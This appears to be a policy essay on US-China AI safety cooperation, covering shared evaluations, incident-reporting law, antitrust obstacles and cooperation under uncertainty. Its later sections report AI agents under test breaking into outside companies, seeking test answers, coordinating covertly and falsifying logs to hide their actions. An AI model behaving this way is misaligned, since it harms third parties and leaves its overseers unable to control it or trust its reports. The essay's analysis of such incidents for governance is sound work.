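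Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is willing to accept a small gain in a rival's capabilities in exchange for safety. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If technical talks look too risky, the two sides can discuss broader approaches to testing instead. He expects even those discussions to be useful, because in a long conversation experts can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. Without any contact, each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

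This is a good reply to the objection, but nobody can yet say what "25 percent safer" means, because safety benchmarks rank the same models differently. A rougher rule would be easier to apply. American engineers could test a method on several of their own models and share it if it improves most of the safety scores and leaves the capability scores roughly unchanged. The government would still have to decide whether to share methods that raise both. Since the Americans already have these methods, any capability gain from sharing them would go to China.

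### A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Shanghai AI Lab agree to test whether models could help people make biological weapons. They start with 100 multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Each question has four answers to choose from, so guessing would get about 25 right. Both teams test the same Chinese open-weight model, and neither has to share anything secret.

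The American team gets a score of 71 from the model and the Chinese team gets 58. Both teams use the same model and questions, so the difference must come mainly from how they prompt or retrain the model. The Chinese team learns that its tests miss some of the model's knowledge, and the Americans learn that Chinese testers may be underestimating a model when they call it safe.

Next they run what Knight and Singer call a wet-lab proxy study, in which people work on a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. Each country recruits 80 people without laboratory training and asks them to grow and modify a harmless bacterium. Half may use the model, and the rest may use only the published literature. Suppose that in each country 18 of the 40 people with the model succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without it. The success rate is then 45 percent with the model and 20 percent without it, a gain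 of 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 45 points, so either country alone could hardly tell a slight danger from a serious one. Because they used the same method, they can pool their results, which narrows the interval to about 11 to 39 points.

The two countries would learn different things from each exchange:

| What they exchange | What China learns | What the United States learns | Should they share it? |
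|---|---|---|---|
| The design of the study and its safety rules | How American testers set up an experiment | Whether Chinese testers work to a similar standard | Yes |
| Scores on the open-weight model | American testers can get more out of it | Chinese tests understate what it can do | Yes, since anyone can download the model |
| The prompts and retraining behind the scores | How to get better performance from its own models, perhaps in other subjects too | Which techniques Chinese testers use or lack | No |
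| Questions about truly dangerous laboratory steps | Which steps American experts consider hardest | Which steps Chinese experts consider hardest | No, each side can write its own |
| Whether an unreleased model has passed an agreed danger level | How far an American company has got | How far a Chinese company has got | Perhaps, as a yes or no |

GCSP expects a similar division, in which governments classify some evaluations and scientists standardize others for open use.

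Sharing even the scores would reveal useful information, though. Once the Chinese team knows that it missed 13 points, it has a reason to search for better techniques and can use the score to check whether it has found them. Those techniques might also improve Chinese models at tasks unrelated to biology. In return, the United States would get a more accurate estimate of the danger from a model that anyone in America can already download.

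## Does it matter that companies, not governments, hold the capability?

Many people who doubt the Cold War comparison start from the fact that governments held the nuclear capability, while companies hold the AI. President Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons in 1962 because his own government owned them. If American officials wanted to tell China whether an unreleased model had passed an agreed danger level, they would first have to ask the company that built it, and no federal law requires the company to answer.

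### What the governments owned

Private organizations did much of the American nuclear work. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and the telephone company AT&T managed Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. But they worked under contract in government-funded laboratories. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and made any new idea about weapon design secret from the moment somebody had it. The Soviet state owned its entire nuclear program. When the two governments agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, each knew where its bombs were and could cancel its tests.

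An AI company decides what to train, pays for it with private money and owns the result. A government that signs an agreement about frontier models therefore has to find out what its companies have and have the legal power to make them comply. Otherwise, a company may put the government in breach of the agreement without its knowledge, or the government may know about the breach and be unable to stop it.

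### Who holds the models at the end of 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Elon Musk's Grok models. The government is one of their customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company contracts worth up to $200 million each, but the companies could survive without the Pentagon's business. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Los Alamos, a government-owned nuclear weapons laboratory, would be very unlikely to defy the government in this way.

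China's best-known developers are also companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) names four that American security agencies singled out in September: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The Chinese state has closer ties to its companies than Washington has to American ones. Chinese companies must let Communist Party members on their staff form a party branch, and a 2017 law requires them to support intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, a large AI developer that owns TikTok, and got one of the unit's three board seats.

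None of this shows that Beijing directs the laboratories' daily work. The American agencies accused the four companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the charge groundless, and even if the government did know, that would not show that it controlled the companies.

The best models from American and Chinese companies are close in quality. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's finding that the leading American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026 in the Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. If the American model was rated about 1,500, it led by some 40 points and would win about 56 percent of votes against the Chinese one. Users' preferences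 are an imperfect guide to capability, but a gap this small suggests that an agreement would have to bind companies in both countries.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up control of it. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Its 671 billion parameters take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so the model fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, although running it takes a powerful server. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Global Times points out that Microsoft had already made R1 available to its cloud customers. The order could remove DeepSeek's products from those agencies' systems, but R1 was still available from Microsoft and on any private drive that held a copy.

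Weapons treaties usually cover things their owners can destroy. Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that all of it had been destroyed. An AI agreement could not eliminate an open-weight model in this way. It could cover only unpublished models, so the longer negotiations took, the more models developers would release before it applied.

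American policy has conflicting aims here. In an interview with Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese models with 80 or 90 percent of the capability of American ones could spread worldwide without safeguards, according to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*. But he also wants American developers to build more open-source models to "push back against China", as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports. The American models might have better safeguards, but users could remove them.

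The two governments could still agree on what a developer must test before it publishes a model's parameters. Until it publishes them, only that company holds the model, so a government at least knows which company to ask.

### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

Private ownership of a dangerous capability has not always prevented an agreement. The private producers of ozone-depleting gases are one example, but the chemical industry is a closer comparison because its products can also be weapons. Companies make phosgene to produce plastics, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries negotiated largely during the Cold War and signed in 1993, therefore had to cover private plants as well as government arsenals.

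The companies had reason to resist, because a visiting inspector might learn how a plant made its most profitable product and tell a competitor. But the American, European and Japanese trade associations helped write the rules, and sent experts to explain to negotiators how plants worked and what records they already kept. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban. They were partly protecting the industry's reputation, since the German company Imhausen-Chemie had just caused a scandal by helping Libya build a poison gas plant.

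From 1988 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. A team acted as the international inspectors and tried to establish whether the plant was making anything forbidden, while the plant's managers tried to protect their secrets. Negotiators learned from the trials how long an inspection took, which records were useful and where inspectors needed to take samples.

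The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A plant must declare its activity if in a year it handles more than one tonne of most chemicals on the second list, or produces more than 30 tonnes of a chemical on the third, such as phosgene. A routine inspection can last up to 96 hours at a second-list plant and 24 hours at a third-list one. Inspectors can analyse samples with an instrument whose library contains only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it cannot identify any others. In the most intrusive kind of inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers, but must then find another way to answer the inspectors' concerns.

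The companies also stood to lose money if their country stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American trade association warned the Senate that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. Even so, inspectors did not visit a private American plant until May 2000, three years after the United States ratified the treaty in April 1997. Congress had passed the law binding companies in October 1998, and the Commerce Department had issued its regulations at the end of 1999.

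The Chemical Weapons Convention barely restricted what chemical companies wanted to sell, since nerve gas was never a large part of their business. A limit on frontier models would restrict the product AI companies care about most, so their support would be much harder to win. Reporting incidents is closer to what the chemical companies accepted, because it takes time and causes some embarrassment but doesn't restrict the product. It should also be easier to organize, since it would involve a few large AI developers instead of thousands of chemical plants.

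### From a company's logs to a foreign capital

The incident channel can carry a warning only if a company notices that something has gone wrong and tells its government, and an official then decides to tell the other country. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large companies to report serious incidents. He also thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. The channel can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable. If companies notice three-quarters of serious incidents and report four-fifths of those, and officials pass on four-fifths of the reports, the other government learns of 48 percent of all serious incidents.

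The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long it can take for a government to learn that a company's AI agents caused an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under the 72-hour reporting rule that some American states will soon impose, OpenAI would then have had until 23 July to report it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent that time wondering whether the American government was responsible.

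At the end of 2026 the duties to report looked like this:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Outside audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not required | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Once, when a developer grows large enough | Starts in January 2027 |
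| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Every year | Reports and audits start in January 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal teams and auditors, to a committee of the company's board | None | Yes, but the government appoints no auditor | Voluntary |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | Providers of public services, to regulators, about illegal content or use | No fixed number of hours | Not required, though many services need a security assessment before launch | In force |
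| China's cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Network operators, to regulators or police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Not required | In force |

The Illinois law is the strictest in America. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires an annual audit, the first of its kind in the country. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports fines of up to $3 million and amendments to protect companies' confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. But legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, so in 2027 developers will only have to file basic information about themselves and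 avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

The law defines that risk by the harm an incident could cause. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 million in property damage. The $1 million is probably a mistake for $1 billion, the amount in the California law that Illinois copied. California's law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It counts a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified their logs but injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether California's law required the company to report.

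A more basic problem for the channel is that these reports go to state governments. California officials may pass a report to the federal government but do not have to. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump replaced it with a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before their release if the developers agree. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed the rules with the largest companies at the White House in August but did not publish them. Beijing can hardly rely on the rules while they remain unpublished.

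On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls inside the company, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document is not a law and sets no single testing method. None of the four layers sends anything to the government, so a company could comply fully without Washington learning of any incident it could share with Beijing.

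China's rules are national and set much shorter deadlines, but regulators wrote them for other purposes. The generative AI rules apply to services that a company offers to the Chinese public, and exempt models that it only develops or tests internally. The cybersecurity rules are mainly about networks that suffer harm. A Chinese agent that escaped during a test and broke into a hospital in Ohio might therefore fall under neither.

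Chinese companies are also reluctant to admit failures. Kyle Chan of Brookings says they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). In October 2026 a group of investigators with roots in California reported that AI agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had sought information from a map app. Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of "third-party models", and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting.

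The company that runs an agent may not have built the model behind it, and the model's developer may be in another country. None of the rules solves this problem. An American developer can watch for trouble if a Chinese customer uses its model through the developer's own servers. If the customer has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how it is used and has nothing to report.

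Washington and Beijing could find such gaps by rehearsing, as the chemical negotiators did. OpenAI and Tencent could each report an invented accident to their own governments, and officials could then try to pass the reports to each other. A rehearsal would force the two governments to decide who will sit at each end of the channel, a question raised by an investor quoted in The Straits Times.

### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

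Some people think private control makes restraint easier, because executives can decide faster than governments. In July 2026 the leading American laboratories acknowledged in a signed statement that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to a lawsuit covered in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In Illinois, by comparison, about 19 months will pass between the final vote on the state's law and the first incident report it requires.

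Bessent thinks the companies need no help from the government to slow down. "They can slow down any time they want to", he told CNBC in an interview posted on 21 September (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Earlier that month, Bessent had told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold developers liable for what they build.

He is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone. But a company that does so can lose customers to competitors, and it reduces the danger only a little because the others carry on. The companies' July statement described this pressure. They might all prefer to slow down together, which is why Amodei asked for an agreement.

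Liability does less than Bessent hopes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point by giving up $50 billion of business. That would reduce the public's expected losses by $200 billion but the company's by at most $10 billion, because the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth. It would therefore do better financially to keep the business. Liability works much better against accidents small enough for the company to pay for.

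An agreement between the companies could solve the incentive problem but may be illegal. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. By late October 2026 four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, applying the Court's reasoning to the September calls. No court had yet decided whether public statements of support amounted to an agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House accord could raise a similar problem, because its signatories promise to meet regularly and set standards.

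Amodei foresaw this and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Bessent told Congress that the laboratories wanted a liability waiver, but the competition waiver Amodei requested would let companies discuss a slowdown while leaving them responsible for any harm they caused. Bessent had some grounds for suspicion, since FedScoop notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is true of tests and audits, which each company can carry out alone, but agreeing on a joint limit on training is much riskier without an exemption.

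The government could give the companies legal protection without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements under federal supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic.

A legal American agreement would still leave out the Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Amodei wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Executives can start a slowdown quickly, but they are poorly placed to extend it to China while they are trying to beat Chinese companies.

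### What the governments can force

Both governments could make their companies do far more than they do now. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Trump told CBS that China has no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes". China does have a large body of regulation, but Trump is right that few Chinese companies would defy a direct order from Xi.

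Washington has strong powers too, including control over chip exports, and Biden based his reporting order on the Defense Production Act. The Trump administration prefers what the president calls "self-policing". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management and independent evaluation. Private ownership therefore does not make a national reporting duty impossible in the United States, where the main obstacle is political.

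Beijing may find it harder to learn what has happened at a company than to control the company. In August 2008 the Chinese dairy company Sanlu told officials in its home city, Shijiazhuang, that its baby milk was contaminated. The Beijing Olympics were about to open, and the city kept the news from its superiors for more than a month. The central government could have closed Sanlu quickly, but it didn't know there was a reason to until September, when New Zealand's government alerted it after hearing from Fonterra, the New Zealand company that part-owned Sanlu. The milk made about 300,000 children ill, and six babies died.

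## Can rivals cooperate against a harm that experts dispute?

Once Beijing learned about Sanlu's contaminated milk, the danger was clear because doctors could find kidney stones in children who drank it. Even if a government knew everything its AI companies know, experts would still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If rivals can cooperate only against a danger they both consider proven, it may be a long time before Washington and Beijing cooperate on AI risk.

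### Three kinds of doubt

People can be unsure whether a harm will happen, how large it would be, or at what point it would set in. Two countries that fish the same stock, for example, may not know whether it can collapse, how much money they would lose if it did, or how many tonnes they can catch before it does. Uncertainty about the point at which harm sets in is especially bad for cooperation.

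*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, that compared doubt about a catastrophe's size with doubt about its timing. Students played in groups of ten, and each received €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, each member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but they could break their pledges.

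Ten groups played each version of the game:

| What the students did not know | Loss for each student | Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

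When the group needs exactly 150 chips and everybody else buys 15, a student who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. Fear of that loss is enough to make him buy the fifteenth. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as the case in which nature itself enforces the agreement. The fear is still enough if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because even €10 is far more than the student saves.

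Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The group can make itself safe if everyone buys 20 chips. But a student who buys 19 saves €1 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only one in a hundred. This costs him €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid him, so he comes out 80 cents ahead. The others can do the same sum. Doubt about the threshold spreads one large penalty over a hundred small steps, and no single step seems worth avoiding. (In the earlier game of restraint, this would make p₁ − p₀ small, and so make it harder for (p₁ − p₀)D to exceed V.)

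The students also broke their pledges more often when they didn't know the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was the only thing they didn't know, students proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. So if nobody knows where the danger begins, an ambitious joint declaration is poor evidence of what governments will do.

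### How much certainty is enough?

If L is the loss, c the cost of a dear chip and b what the chip pays each player, a group can sustain full cooperation only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

L/(c − b) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to guarantee safety, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not have saved any of these groups.

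Real governments can learn more as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia played a ten-round game in groups of six. At first, most groups knew only that they would need to contribute somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some received a warning that narrowed the range. Three of ten groups reached the midpoint, $120, without a warning, compared with four of ten when the warning gave a range of $84 to $156 and seven of ten when it gave a range of $108 to $132. With so few groups, even the improvement with the narrowest range could be due to chance.

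These players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody can give the two governments such odds for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other researchers found no significant difference.

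An agreement on AI is not hopeless. The tolerable range of uncertainty about where the danger begins grows with the potential loss, so students who stood to lose €150 could have tolerated a range of 158 chips. A government that thought AI might destroy its country could therefore have reason to hold back even if it had little idea where the danger began. Governments can also change the rules of the game, which the students in the laboratory could not do.

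### Did the Cold War rivals agree about the dangers?

The superpowers sometimes acted against a danger before everyone was convinced of it. This matters for AI, which, as the writers Hatz surveyed point out, has had no event like Hiroshima to convince everyone. In the late 1950s American scientists disagreed about fallout from nuclear tests. Linus Pauling, a chemist, warned that it would cause cancers and birth defects on a large scale, while Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, thought the risk was negligible. Scientists still disagreed about small doses of radiation in 1963, when the two superpowers and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere. The signatories did not all need to share Pauling's fears, because the ban had other attractions, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

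Britain doubted that its sulphur was killing Scandinavian fish, but it still signed the 1979 air pollution convention, which required very little of it. When other countries agreed six years later to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent, Britain cited those doubts as a reason to stay out. Evidently, governments can accept an agreement despite scientific doubt when it is cheap to carry out, but doubt is a greater obstacle when the agreement is expensive.

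### The ozone treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the gases do not burn and hardly react with anything. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, but Molina and Rowland argued that because the gases hardly react, they would drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet radiation would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reactions unchanged.

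The producers replied that governments should wait for proof. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Meanwhile the forecasts kept changing, and after ten years of research the danger looked smaller than it had at the start. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

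In March 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the early 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, and others blamed winds or solar activity.

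Experts were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and required countries to halve it by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody could explain it. The Soviet Union signed that December. A special clause let it finish CFC plants already in its five-year plan.

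While diplomats were meeting in Montreal, an American research aircraft was flying from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments measured the highest levels of reactive chlorine exactly where the ozone was disappearing. The scientists announced their first results two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, and in March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were to blame. Within days, DuPont said it would phase them out.

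### What substitutes contributed

The industry had begun to change its position before scientists settled the cause. In September 1986 an American association of CFC producers and users accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. DuPont had cut back its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them alone, whereas a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

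Substitutes for CFCs let people keep their refrigerators. In the poker-chip game, this is like lowering the price of the expensive chips. If those had cost less than 20 cents each, a student would have lost more by withholding one than he saved, even with the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of cuts would exceed their costs even if the United States acted alone, and that the treaty's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs. With a margin that large, the decision hardly depended on exactly how much ozone CFCs destroyed.

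The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country that would lose more from such restrictions than it gains from free riding will join if it expects others to join. The restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem without anyone having to locate a threshold.

The two governments will find it hard to copy either the substitutes or the trade restrictions for AI. A customer who wants the most capable model will not accept a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers research that may offer the closest thing to a substitute. The research tries to separate a model's ability to predict from its ability to act. A model without goals could still answer a chemist's questions, but it would not carry out tasks such as booking flights, and companies are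 selling agents precisely because they act. The United States and China could use trade restrictions to bring other countries into an agreement. The restrictions would work less well between the two countries, because Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and so has less left to withhold.

### Where opinion on AI stands

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and organizations, including China, nominated advisers, but the United States did not, and it declined to endorse the report.

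The report by Bengio and colleagues covers all three kinds of doubt. Some experts consider it implausible that AI could escape human control, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. On the size of the harm, some take the possibility of human extinction seriously. The disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. The third doubt, about the point at which the danger sets in, is the kind that ruined the students' cooperation. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess when a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify compulsory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, several abilities might combine in ways that made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed it.

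Expert forecasts differ widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and more than a third of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument between the two groups barely narrowed the gap. These figures are several years old, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes assessing this risk as much more a matter of prediction than of experiment.

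The two governments emphasize different things in public. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rediff cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The American position is less dismissive than Trump's speech suggests. In Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent describes the dialogue with Beijing as a guard against shared risks and "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Both countries also endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February that called for secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global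 summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

Statements like these are weak evidence of what leaders believe, because leaders have a reason to recommend caution when their country is behind and to play down the danger when it is ahead.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The February report covers evidence up to December 2025. By then, researchers had seen models evade oversight mainly in laboratory settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, however, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's real systems.

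dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the software they used was not meant for communication between them. Their activity also extended to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and were looking for answers to the test. METR, a research organization that examined the incident for itself, thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

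Hugging Face and OpenAI have both confirmed the breach. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure.

People disagree about what caused these incidents. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some critics blame poor security at the companies, while others fear that agents could pursue aims of their own. The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts both explanations. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that OpenAI neglected basic precautions, but also that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After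 OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, says this matters because greater skill usually corrects an AI system's mistakes but makes a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

The panel is not fully independent of the February report, since Bengio co-chairs it. It also defines loss of control more broadly. Under the panel's definition, people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The February report's definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents came close to meeting the panel's definition for a few days but never met the February report's. Two officials could therefore agree on everything that happened in July and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

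The incident is good evidence that agents outside a laboratory can pursue a goal nobody gave them, work together and hide what they did. It provides much less evidence about how large a future harm could be. It apparently injured nobody, and people stopped it. The test was also designed to elicit hacking skill, so the agents were more aggressive than an ordinary customer's would be. Nor does the incident show how much more capable agents would have to become before people could no longer stop them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat this uncertainty as reassurance.

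Such an incident can change people's opinions without bringing them into agreement. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of happening if current training methods are fundamentally unsafe and a 20 percent chance if companies are merely careless. An official who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the methods were fundamentally unsafe should now raise that to 25 percent. A colleague who had thought the chance was 1 percent should raise it to about 3 percent. Both are now much more worried, but the first still thinks the danger is more than eight times as likely as the second does. A third official, who thinks carelessness was just as likely to produce the incident, has no reason to change his mind.

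### Do Washington and Beijing fear the same harms?

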